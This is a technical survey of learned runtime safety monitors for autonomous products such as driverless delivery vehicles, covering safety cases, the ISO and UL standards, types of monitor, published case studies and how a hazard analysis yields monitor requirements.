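# Learned safety monitors in the safety cases, standards and regulation of autonomous products

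## Autonomous products, safety cases and the main safety standards

A learned safety monitor is a trained model that runs inside an autonomous product and raises an alarm when another component may be about to cause harm. An autonomous product is a machine that moves or acts without human supervision. Driverless cars are the best-known kind. UL's *Intent and key principles*, an overview of the American safety standard ANSI/UL 4600, adds mining vehicles, farming vehicles and light drones. A passenger can still pick the destination, for example, and a mechanic can change the brake pads. But the machine operates without human intervention between a defined starting state and a defined end state, according to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*.

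Removing the driver from a vehicle removes a safeguard. ISO 26262, the established standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the safety of vehicle electronics, grades a dangerous event partly by its controllability, meaning the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless vehicle has no driver to react, so its own architecture must take over. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built in a simulator, with a complete safety case for its trained component. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, with a high risk of death, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can brake. In a driverless vehicle, the same miss would be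 just as severe, but there would be no driver to brake.

### A delivery vehicle, and some vocabulary

The running example is an invented driverless delivery vehicle that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along residential streets. Its camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a trained model that draws a box around each person in the image, and the driving software plans a path around the boxes. A learned monitor checks the detector, which is the monitored component, while the vehicle drives. When the detector has probably missed someone, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers emergency braking. The vehicle travels ten metres for every second between the miss and the braking.

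Most of the vocabulary for what can go wrong here comes from ISO 21448, another road-vehicle standard. ISO (2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. If the detector fails to mark a woman on the kerb, that is an error inside the system; the hazard begins when the vehicle drives on towards her. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, not zero risk. Its definition of "unreasonable" refers to the moral concepts of society, so engineers cannot decide alone which risks are unreasonable.

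The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, for which engineers design the product. A safety claim holds only under those conditions. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very narrow ODD for SMIRK: a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even so, the safety case for the trained component ran to 34 separate items, from data sets to test logs. A safety case is much harder to make for a residential street, with its parked cars, cyclists and low winter sun.

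A fallback is what the system does after an alarm. It is usually meant to reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that lowers the risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. Shinde and colleagues sort fallbacks by whether they end in a standstill, in restricted driving such as a slow pull-over to the shoulder, or in unrestricted driving on duplicate equipment. They also distinguish the fallback a system is designed to perform from the one that is possible in a given scene, since something may be blocking the shoulder. Emergency braking ends in a standstill and is attractive because it needs little planning, but a van that stops suddenly for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Borg and colleagues rated such "ghost braking" as potentially fatal and, because the driver has no chance to counteract it, as barely controllable.

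### Why a trained component is hard to assure

Conventional safety engineering checks a component against its specification. For a braking controller, reviewers inspect the code against a written description of what the controller must do, and testers derive their test cases from the same description. A pedestrian detector has no such specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?"

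*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates that a dictionary is little help in specifying what a pedestrian detector must detect. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes a man in a wheelchair, although the vehicle must stop for him too. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" brings the text closer to the intent, but the detector's input is an array of pixel values, and nobody has a complete rule for identifying people from pixel values.

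Developers therefore specify by example. They collect images, label the people in them and train a model to reproduce the labels. According to the white paper, data may be the only way to define some functions. Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set can replace a specification. A specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, while a training set is a finite sample that may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so they tend to be scarce in the data. Training can also fit the model to incidental details of the images, and streets keep changing after training ends. The two views are compatible, because the data may be the best available definition of the function and still be too incomplete to check the component against.

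SMIRK provides a small example of this. Its simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three of them, all adults in casual or business clothes, and kept the only child and the only construction worker for the final verification. They could not tell from any document whether the trained model would mark a child as a pedestrian, so they had to run it and count how often it did.

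Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable when the specification is missing. They weighted each method by the strength of its recommendation. The table gives the results.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the program | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the program | 0.26 | 0.97 |

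They scored the two obstacles separately, and both apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians. The estimate dates from 2018, so it measures the problem as it stood before ISO published its newer standards for such components.

In practice, a numerical target replaces the specification. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives one for a camera-based stop sign detector. The calculation starts from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving and takes into account how many signs the vehicle will meet, the camera's frame rate and the stopping distance. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Testers can check this, but the requirement allows errors in the other 5% of frames and doesn't specify which frames those are.

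### Claim, argument and evidence

Nobody can prove such a component correct against a full specification, so its makers have to argue that the product is safe enough. They do so in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

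Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results or simulations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the delivery vehicle, still without its monitor, a miniature safety case might read:

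- Claim: on its residential streets, by day and at up to 10 m/s, the risk that the vehicle hits a pedestrian crossing its path is acceptably low.
- Argument: the vehicle stops in time if the detector reports the pedestrian while there is still room to stop and the brakes then work. The risk is acceptable if both happen reliably enough.
- Sub-claim about the brakes: from 10 m/s the loaded vehicle stops within the distance that the design assumes. Evidence: brake tests on dry and wet track.
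- Sub-claim about the detector: it reports pedestrians beyond that distance reliably enough. Evidence: its results on labelled images of such streets that the developers kept out of training.

The brake tests are ordinary engineering, but the detector's sub-claim is harder to support because it is about people and the evidence is about frames. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians in 95% of frames. If its misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five successive frames about once in three million times (0.05 to the fifth power). But a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge looks much the same in all five. In the worst case, the misses all fall on the same people, and one pedestrian in twenty goes undetected throughout. These two miss rates differ by a factor of 160,000, but both are consistent with the same test score, so accurate evidence can still lead to a badly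 wrong conclusion.

Borg and colleagues partly address this with a requirement on sequences of images. In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten images a second, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This rules out most clusters of misses, at least for the pedestrians and lighting in the test data.

Lee and colleagues doubt that the safety cases of aviation and nuclear power carry over to AI, because those safety cases assume precise specifications and predictable behaviour. Their main concern is generative AI, whose makers discover many of its abilities only after training. A detector with fixed weights is more predictable, since the same image should yield the same boxes every time. Of their two objections, only the lack of a precise specification applies fully to the delivery vehicle.

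### The standards in brief

Four standards bear on a safety case of this kind:

- ISO 26262 deals with what happens if something breaks: the draft of its coming third edition, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and leaves out nominal performance.
- ISO 21448 deals with a system that works as designed when the design is not good enough, a shortfall that ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) terms a functional insufficiency.
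- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives its subject as the risk from inadequate outputs and errors of AI elements such as trained models.
- ANSI/UL 4600 deals with whether the safety case for an autonomous product is complete and sound.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a snapped camera cable in the delivery vehicle. It offers little help if the camera and detector are working as designed but the detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, because it assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO makes this point in the introduction to ISO 21448 and mentions machine learning by name. Most of what can go wrong with a trained detector or a trained monitor involves no fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers.

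The main safety standards do not specify how much a trained component may count for in a safety case. In a set of slides on the automotive standards, Critical Systems Labs quotes ISO/PAS 8800 as stating that it is "not possible" to give detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk from AI to an acceptable level. ISO instead offers principles for an argument that each project must build for itself. UL likewise sets no acceptable level of risk in ANSI/UL 4600. ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and ISO (2026) lists a proposal for a separate part of ISO/PAS 8800 on definitions and concepts.

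### Adding a monitor that can fail too

If the makers of the delivery vehicle add the learned monitor, their safety case gains the sub-claim that when the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor raises an alarm early enough for emergency braking to work. With good evidence for that claim, the safety case would no longer have to rely on the detector alone. The monitor's safety credit is the amount of risk reduction that the safety case attributes to it.

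But the monitor is also a trained model. Specifying when the detector has missed someone is no easier than specifying what a pedestrian is, so the evidence for the monitor is also a count of successes on recorded data. The monitor can fail to respond to a dangerous error (a missed alarm) or stop the vehicle when nothing dangerous is happening (a false alarm). If it uses the same camera as the detector, low sun may make both fail at once.

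SMIRK also contains a trained monitor, but Borg and colleagues designed its alarm to prevent braking, whereas an alarm in the delivery vehicle causes it. When the radar data indicate a collision within four seconds and the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does not, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. A false alarm in the delivery vehicle therefore causes a needless stop, while one in SMIRK can leave only the driver to brake for a real person.

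The evidence for SMIRK's monitor is also thin. The developers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians but only 100 with unfamiliar objects, represented by spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. They concede that using a simulator limits the validity of such negative examples in particular, and they insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The central question is how much protection a safety case may claim from a monitor that is itself a fallible trained model. If the monitor catches some of the detector's misses, a safety case that claims nothing for it leaves out real protection. But claiming the full catch rate from a test set would repeat the mistake of the five frames, because the monitor may fail on the same pedestrians that the detector misses.

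## What a learned safety monitor is and how it is built

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and raises an alarm when the system violates a safety condition or may soon do so. In a learned safety monitor, developers train the alarm rule on data instead of writing it by hand. For the delivery vehicle, they could collect images in which the pedestrian detector missed someone and images in which it missed nobody, then train a second model to distinguish them.

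*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a monitor as a function that takes the sequence of observations so far and returns the estimated risk, between 0 and 1, of a violation within a set number of time steps. The alarm goes off when that risk exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed violations but more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

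Some errors remain at any threshold because situations with different true risks can produce identical sensor readings. Skurka and colleagues use the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor has only the positions that the plane's sensors report, so even an ideal monitor must give the same score to two situations with the same readings. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, with no probability of failure. A trained model's score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability either.

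### Rule checkers, second copies and tests

A traditional monitor is a hand-written rule, such as braking when the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by the closing speed is under two seconds. Reviewers can read this rule and check every case. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) consider such monitors effective where sensors can measure the relevant state and engineers can write down the hazard. Neither condition holds for a camera image, and a safety engineer would learn very little from a rule over the neural network's activations.

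The two-second rule also needs a distance. If that distance comes from the detector's boxes, a pedestrian the detector misses has no distance and the rule never fires. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says more generally that a monitor is only as valid as the representations it receives. Designers who want formal guarantees therefore normally forbid the monitor to use the outputs of trained components. This makes monitors weaker, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls a major bottleneck. The paper derives conditions under which a monitor may use those outputs and keep its guarantee. A learned monitor usually has no such guarantee, but it can work directly on the image.

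A learned monitor is also different from a second copy of the component. An identical copy of the detector would draw the same boxes on the same image and miss the same people. It could reveal a hardware fault, such as corrupted memory in one copy, but not something both failed to learn. A second detector with different training would sometimes disagree with the first, and engineers can use the pair as a monitor by treating that disagreement as an alarm.

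Offline testing before release uses images that people have labelled and gives an average error rate. On the street, a monitor has to identify the individual frames with errors as they occur, without labels.

### Monitors of conditions, inputs and model behaviour

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds by what they check. The table applies their classification to the delivery vehicle, whose ODD is residential streets by day at up to 10 m/s.

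| Kind of monitor | What it checks | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Whether operating conditions are those of the design | Dusk falls during a late delivery and the detector starts to miss people; a light sensor reveals that it is no longer day | At noon, the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | Water on the lens blurs the image and the detector loses a cyclist | The woman at the hedge again, since the image as a whole looks ordinary |
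| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | Whether the model's internal activity or output looks abnormal | A man's box vanishes for one frame and then returns | A child whom the detector never marks, so that no box ever vanishes |

Most ODD monitors are hand-written rules over measurements such as position, speed or weather, which makes them comparatively easy to verify, but an ODD monitor can also be learned. Torfah's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* describes a framework that trains a monitor to predict from a sequence of observations when a system is about to leave its ODD.

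OOD monitors usually have to be learned, because the training data is the only description of what counts as familiar. A simple monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges of each image and flags values that are extreme relative to the training data. This can catch a change in how a scene looks, such as fog. Recognising unfamiliar content, such as a person in an inflatable costume, requires a model that can interpret the image. Unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for error, since the monitored detector may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one.

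OMS monitors target the detector's errors more directly. Some compare the network's internal activations with those recorded during correct detections, and others use its confidence score, an estimate of its uncertainty, or the consistency of its output over time. Dario and colleagues note that much of the literature calls such methods OOD detectors, although an unusual activation may come from an unusual input or from the model's own mistake. Whatever disturbs the detector may also disturb the signals these monitors depend on. Some monitors examine only the activations behind each bounding box, so they cannot catch a pedestrian who has no box. The delivery vehicle therefore needs a monitor that looks for missing objects, as some earlier work on traffic signs did.

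The three kinds of monitor complement each other. In Dario and colleagues' experiment on runway detection, a combination caught more errors than any single monitor but also raised more false alarms.

### Learning from degraded images

An early recipe for building a learned monitor comes from the universities of York and Oxford. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out seven steps and tried them on a model that reads speed-limit signs:

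1. Identify what could degrade the input, and how to imitate it. They chose haze and blur. Haze mixes every pixel value x with a fog colour C, giving x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but fog). Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.
2. Apply every combination of degradations to a clean data set. Five levels of haze and five of blur turned 4,110 small images of German signs into 25 data sets with 102,750 images in all.
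3. Run the component on each data set and record its accuracy. On the clean images it was 98%.
4. Label each data set by the accuracy. At 70% or more the vehicle may drive normally (15 data sets), between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed (7), and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person (3).
5. Split the labelled images into a training set and a test set.
6. Train the monitor, here a small neural network, to predict the label from the image.
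7. Test the monitor on degraded images kept out of training.

In operation, the monitor runs alongside the sign reader on the same camera images, and its output determines whether the vehicle carries on, slows down or stops. It resembles an OOD monitor because it uses only the input and needs no access to the sign reader's internals. However, its training labels come from the sign reader's measured performance, so it can learn to ignore haze that doesn't impair the sign reader.

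The monitor assigned the right label to 92% of test images. A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 equally large data sets had that label. The test was fairly easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so versions of the same photograph almost certainly ended up in both the training and test sets. The haze and blur were also synthetic and uniform across each image. They present the experiment as a demonstration and did not tune the network extensively.

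A more basic limit is that the labels describe a level of degradation, not an individual mistake. Suppose the sign reader gets 75% of signs right at some level of haze. Every image at that level has the label "drive normally", so a monitor with a perfect score would give no warning on any of them, including the quarter that the sign reader gets wrong. A monitor built this way for the delivery vehicle could warn of fog, but it would not warn of the woman at the hedge unless the developers had thought in step 1 of low contrast between clothing and background.

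### Forecasting a safety metric

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, took a different approach. Their monitor forecasts a safety metric, a number that measures how close the whole system is to breaking a safety requirement. Their main case is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The requirement is to stay within 5 metres of the line, so the metric at time t is:

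y(t) = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m

A negative value is safe, and a value of zero or more is a violation. The "actual" distance comes from a separate measurement, such as satellite positioning, not from the neural network being monitored.

The monitor takes as input recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the neural network, and the conditions of the run, such as cloud cover and time of day. It uses these to predict a probability distribution for the metric at each of the next few seconds. It raises an alarm if the highest predicted value in that period reaches zero.

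The designer chooses which predicted value the monitor uses, and Sharifi and colleagues recommend one from the cautious tail of the distribution. Suppose the aircraft is 4.2 m from the line, so the metric is −0.8. The median forecast peaks at 4.6 m, which is still safe, but the 99.5th percentile, which the model gives a 0.5% chance of being exceeded, peaks at 5.3 m. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm if it used the tail but not if it used the median.

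They trained four forecasting models on 1,996 simulated taxi runs of about 200 seconds each. A second requirement limited the aircraft's heading error to 5 degrees. The other case study, a lane-keeping car in a driving simulator, had far less data, with 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. The forecasts covered three seconds, roughly the minimum time a person needs to take over. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate model overall, and the table gives its results. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

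| Requirement | Precision / recall, median | Precision / recall, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 0.99 / 0.985 | 0.92 / more than 0.999 |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.93 |
| Car within 5 m of the lane centre | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.985 |

For the aircraft's distance from the centreline, moving from the median to the tail cut the average number of missed violations from 729 to 17 and raised the number of false alarms from 348 to 4,026. For heading, more than two-thirds of alarms were false at the cautious setting. Heading violations were rarer, so the model had fewer examples to learn from.

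The monitor took about 2 milliseconds per forecast. For comparison, Sharifi and colleagues cite a limit of 10 milliseconds for the planning and control cycle in an autonomous racing competition. The model took up about 175 MB of graphics memory, and its peak use was 700 MB in the largest configuration. Results for the car were similar. The researchers measured all this on a data-centre processor, and the hardware in a vehicle may be slower.

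The near-perfect recall for the centreline probably overstates how well the monitor would warn of a new danger. The test data came from later parts of the same simulated runs as the training data. In many of those runs, the aircraft locked on to an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one and kept following it. The scoring rule also counts violations that have already begun, so some of the correct forecasts must have been easy predictions that an aircraft already off course would stay off course.

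### When the model is wrong and when the system is unsafe

The York monitor estimates whether a model is likely to be wrong, while Sharifi and colleagues' monitor estimates whether the system is about to become unsafe. A model error can be harmless, as in Sharifi and colleagues' example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Danger can also arise without a model error. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when a child runs out from behind a parked van six metres ahead. Even if the detector marks her at once, the vehicle may not be able to stop in time. A monitor that checks only for detector errors would raise no alarm, because the detector was right.

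Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, work through a case in which whether missed detections cause a crash depends on how long they last. A car approaches a stationary car, and a tracking program remembers objects that the camera-based detector has reported. The tracker loses the stationary car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses cause a crash. At the assumed ten frames a second, the detector has to fail for 1.4 seconds without a break.

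The experiment used a simpler and more cautious test, counting any missed object in a region directly ahead as hazardous. The figures imply that the detector missed something in roughly 40% or more of the test images, but made a hazardous miss in only about one in 200. A monitor that correctly flagged every detector error would therefore interrupt the drive constantly, almost always with no safety benefit.

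Forecasting hazards also bears more directly on the main claim of a safety case, but it needs a metric that the system can measure while it operates. For the delivery vehicle, the natural metric is the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If the detector supplies that distance, a pedestrian it misses does not affect the metric. Radar or a laser scanner could supply the distance instead, but if those sensors found pedestrians reliably, a hand-written braking rule might do much of the learned monitor's job. Predicting detector errors is harder to connect to actual harm, but it remains possible when the camera is the only sensor that can tell a person from a hedge. Hazard analysis then has to establish which errors could lead to harm.

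### Newer designs

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) extends hazard prediction from one component to the whole driving system. Its monitor combines signals from perception, prediction, planning and control over the last ten frames to estimate whether the car will crash within three seconds. The researchers tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe frames, it flagged 47% of the dangerous frames in a motorway scenario and 76% at an intersection, more than the hand-written rules it was compared with. On the motorway, only one in five flagged frames was dangerous.

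These figures are much lower than those for the taxiing aircraft. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Cheng and colleagues counted only frames before the collision, so detecting a failure already under way could not improve their monitor's score. They also caution that three seconds may not be enough time to intervene.

They also automated the search for scenarios that the monitor scores badly. A program varies earlier scenarios, runs them in the simulator and measures how far the monitor's scores are from what happened. It focuses on regions with large errors but still samples elsewhere, then retrains the monitor on the results. On dangerous scenarios that the original monitor had missed, the retrained monitor's combined score for precision and recall was up to 9.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative way of choosing scenarios. In the York recipe, people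 instead choose the difficult conditions in advance.

Other designs put more structure into the monitor so that it is easier to reason about. Skurka and colleagues learn a probabilistic model of how the system moves between states, rather than training a model to go straight from observations to an alarm. Their model has a range for each probability instead of a single value. For example, it might put the probability that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out in the next second between 2% and 10%. The monitor then uses the values within the ranges that give the highest risk. If the true behaviour lies within the learned ranges, the monitor never gives a lower risk than an ideal monitor would. That condition is hard to confirm on a real street, since the method assumes that engineers already know the possible states and transitions.

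*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) combines learning with hand-written rules. A trained encoder (a model that turns an image into a compact set of numbers) supplies information about quantities such as distance, speed and clearance, and a fixed formula uses it to check the safety rule. Operators could change the delivery vehicle's minimum clearance from 1 metre to 1.5 metres near a school without retraining. The formula can be inspected, but it depends on the encoder's reading of the image, so the method has to allow for errors in that reading.

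### Monitors that explain their alarms

Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor so that engineers can find out what caused an alarm, which makes the alarm more useful. It sorts driving conditions into groups, each represented by a typical image, and for each group learns a readable rule of the form "if conditions resemble these, expect a miss". The rules are "fuzzy", meaning conditions can partly belong to a group. From about 6,100 road images, the monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable: dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues then listed both as exclusions in a specification of the ODD.

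The monitor did much less well as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues report in their abstract that it increased safety more than existing monitors do, but it prevented none of the hazardous misses in the test on them. Its advantage was fewer needless interventions, which occurred in only 3% of images, compared with 39% to 77% for the alternatives. The team attributes the lack of safety gain to the exclusions, which had already removed the worst conditions. The rules were evidently useful for setting the limits of the ODD, but the results give little reason to rely on them for emergency braking.

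Some newer driving models output a written explanation of their reasoning along with the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that check whether the explanation and the path agree. The simplest matches the text against a dictionary of 200 phrases and compares the matches with the path's speed, acceleration and curvature. Others give the text and the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which can handle wording that isn't in the dictionary. If the text describes slowing for a pedestrian but the path continues at 10 m/s, an engineer can immediately see what is wrong.

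Agreement between text and path is weaker evidence, because both may overlook the same pedestrian. The text can also stay plausible when the driving fails. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested whether a change in a driving model's explanation signalled a failure in its planned path, by comparing its explanations for clean and artificially degraded images. Under severe noise, this check caught only 63% of failures and raised false alarms in 27% of the harmless cases, because the model kept producing fluent explanations while its planned path broke down. A vehicle on the road could not run the check in this form, since it has no clean image for comparison.

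## From hazard analysis to requirements on the monitor

Before developers train a monitor, they have to decide which errors should trigger an alarm and how early it must come. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, gives them a basis for both decisions. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) complain that developers often monitor whatever information happens to be available, or rely on engineering judgement alone.

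In the risk assessment of ISO 26262, engineers start the search for hazards from a malfunction. Under ISO 21448 they start from a situation that the design handles badly, and in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) they start from a command that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The delivery vehicle needs all three methods, because a snapped camera cable, low sun and a badly timed brake command can each cause it to hit someone.

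### Rating a malfunction under ISO 26262

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that are common in normal use. Controllability runs up to C3, where the people involved can hardly avoid the harm. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a grade, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), most low-risk combinations receive QM (ordinary quality management), and only the worst receive D, the highest of the grades A to D.

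Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *SAFARI* that is close to the running example. A car with a driver is slowing for an urban junction at 40 km/h when its motor produces unrequested drive force. A pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event S3 and E4 but only C1, because the driver still had room to brake, and the table gives ASIL B for that combination. In the driverless delivery vehicle, the same event would be rated C3, and therefore ASIL D, unless the engineers assume that the pedestrian will get out of the way.

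Even a part graded QM can cause harm through the design shortfalls that ISO 21448 covers, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* points out.

### Triggering conditions under ISO 21448

A triggering condition is a feature of the scene that exposes a weakness in the design, such as low sun for a camera-based detector. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns worn-out sensor electronics, bad calibration and crashed firmware mainly to ISO 26262, and fog, dirt on a radar cover and stray reflections to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the camera belongs to both, and a team that keeps a separate list for each standard could easily leave it off both.

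*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives a definition that engineers can test in a simulator. A scenario is a triggering condition if, at any moment before it ends, it exposes a gap in the system's abilities that pushes a safety measure g below zero. For the delivery vehicle, g could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian in its path minus the distance it needs to stop. The scenario with the woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is a triggering condition if the detector misses her long enough to make g negative, but not if it loses her for one frame at 40 metres.

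*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) finds such conditions systematically by working backwards from the hazard. Its example is a car that parks itself and may hit a pedestrian. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram that splits an unwanted event into the events that cause it, and attaches operating conditions to each branch. Rain, fog, snow, light, sun angle and speed affect whether the detector finds the pedestrian, and wet, snowy or gravelly surfaces affect whether the brakes work. Each condition then gets measurable limits, such as visibility in metres for fog and lux for light, so that a monitor can compare readings with them.

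### Unsafe control actions in STPA

STPA comes from an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Its premise, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, summarise it, is that most accidents in complex software-heavy systems do not begin with a broken part. They begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts therefore draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and for every command they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

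- the controller does not give the command when safety requires it;
- the controller gives the command when it causes harm;
- the command comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The method is not specific to vehicles: *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) derives a rule for a monitor from a hazard analysis of a simulated emergency-braking system. The loss to prevent is death or injury in a collision, and the hazard is too small a gap to the object ahead. This hazard can arise if the speed controller keeps accelerating during emergency braking because the braking controller has not updated the status signal that announces it. The monitor must therefore check that the status signal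 is not zero whenever deceleration exceeds a set value.

They then injected that fault. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and the gap shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the gap shrank that far. Monitors at the speed controller and on the data network detected nothing, because both parts were working correctly. In a second test, malicious messages delayed the network traffic, and the network monitor gave the earlier warning. The analysis thus helps engineers decide where to put a monitor as well as what it should check.

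These monitors are all hand-written rules over signals inside the car, and the test covers two scenarios in one simulated system. For the delivery vehicle, the same chain leads from a collision back to "the detector does not mark a pedestrian in the vehicle's path", and no internal signal shows this failure. A learned monitor replaces the hand-written rule at the end of the chain, but the developers can derive its task in the same way.

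### Four requirements for the delivery vehicle

**Warning time.** A monitor must predict a violation early enough for the corrective action to work (Sharifi, 2024, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*). A vehicle braking from speed v at deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 5 m/s². Detection and reaction take another half-second, which adds 5 metres, so the alarm must come at least 15 metres before the pedestrian. This requirement is slightly strict because part of the half-second has already passed when the alarm sounds, and the difference serves as a margin.

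The 15-metre distance assumes that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². If wet leaves cut that to 3 m/s², the distance grows to about 22 metres, even though the camera and detector are unchanged. To stop for the child who runs out six metres ahead, the vehicle could be travelling at no more than about 5.6 m/s. That hazard therefore leads to a requirement on the driving software, which must slow the vehicle beside parked vans.

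**Missed alarms.** Suppose the detector fails to report one pedestrian in 1,000 in time, and the safety case allows an uncaught failure for at most one in 10,000. The monitor may then miss at most one in ten of the detector's failures, and an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. The requirement must be stated as a share of those failures, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would still be right about 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians. Testing whether a real monitor meets this limit is a separate problem.

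**False alarms.** At ten images a second, the monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the developers accept one needless emergency stop in 100 hours of driving, it can raise a false alarm on at most one image in 3.6 million. The crash-prediction monitor of Cheng and colleagues, set to give false alarms on 5% of safe images, would flag 1,800 images an hour. Many of these would fall within the same few seconds, so there would be fewer stops than flagged images, but still far too many. Developers can require an alarm on several images in a row before the vehicle brakes, but each extra image shortens the warning by a tenth of a second, or one metre.

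**Covered conditions.** The monitor has to meet the other three requirements under each triggering condition. Averaging its performance over all driving would hide a failure that occurs whenever the sun is low. For each condition, the developers can show that the monitor meets those requirements, add another safeguard such as radar, or exclude the condition from the ODD.

The table lists the results, using invented tolerances for missed and false alarms and distances calculated from the assumed speed, braking and reaction time.

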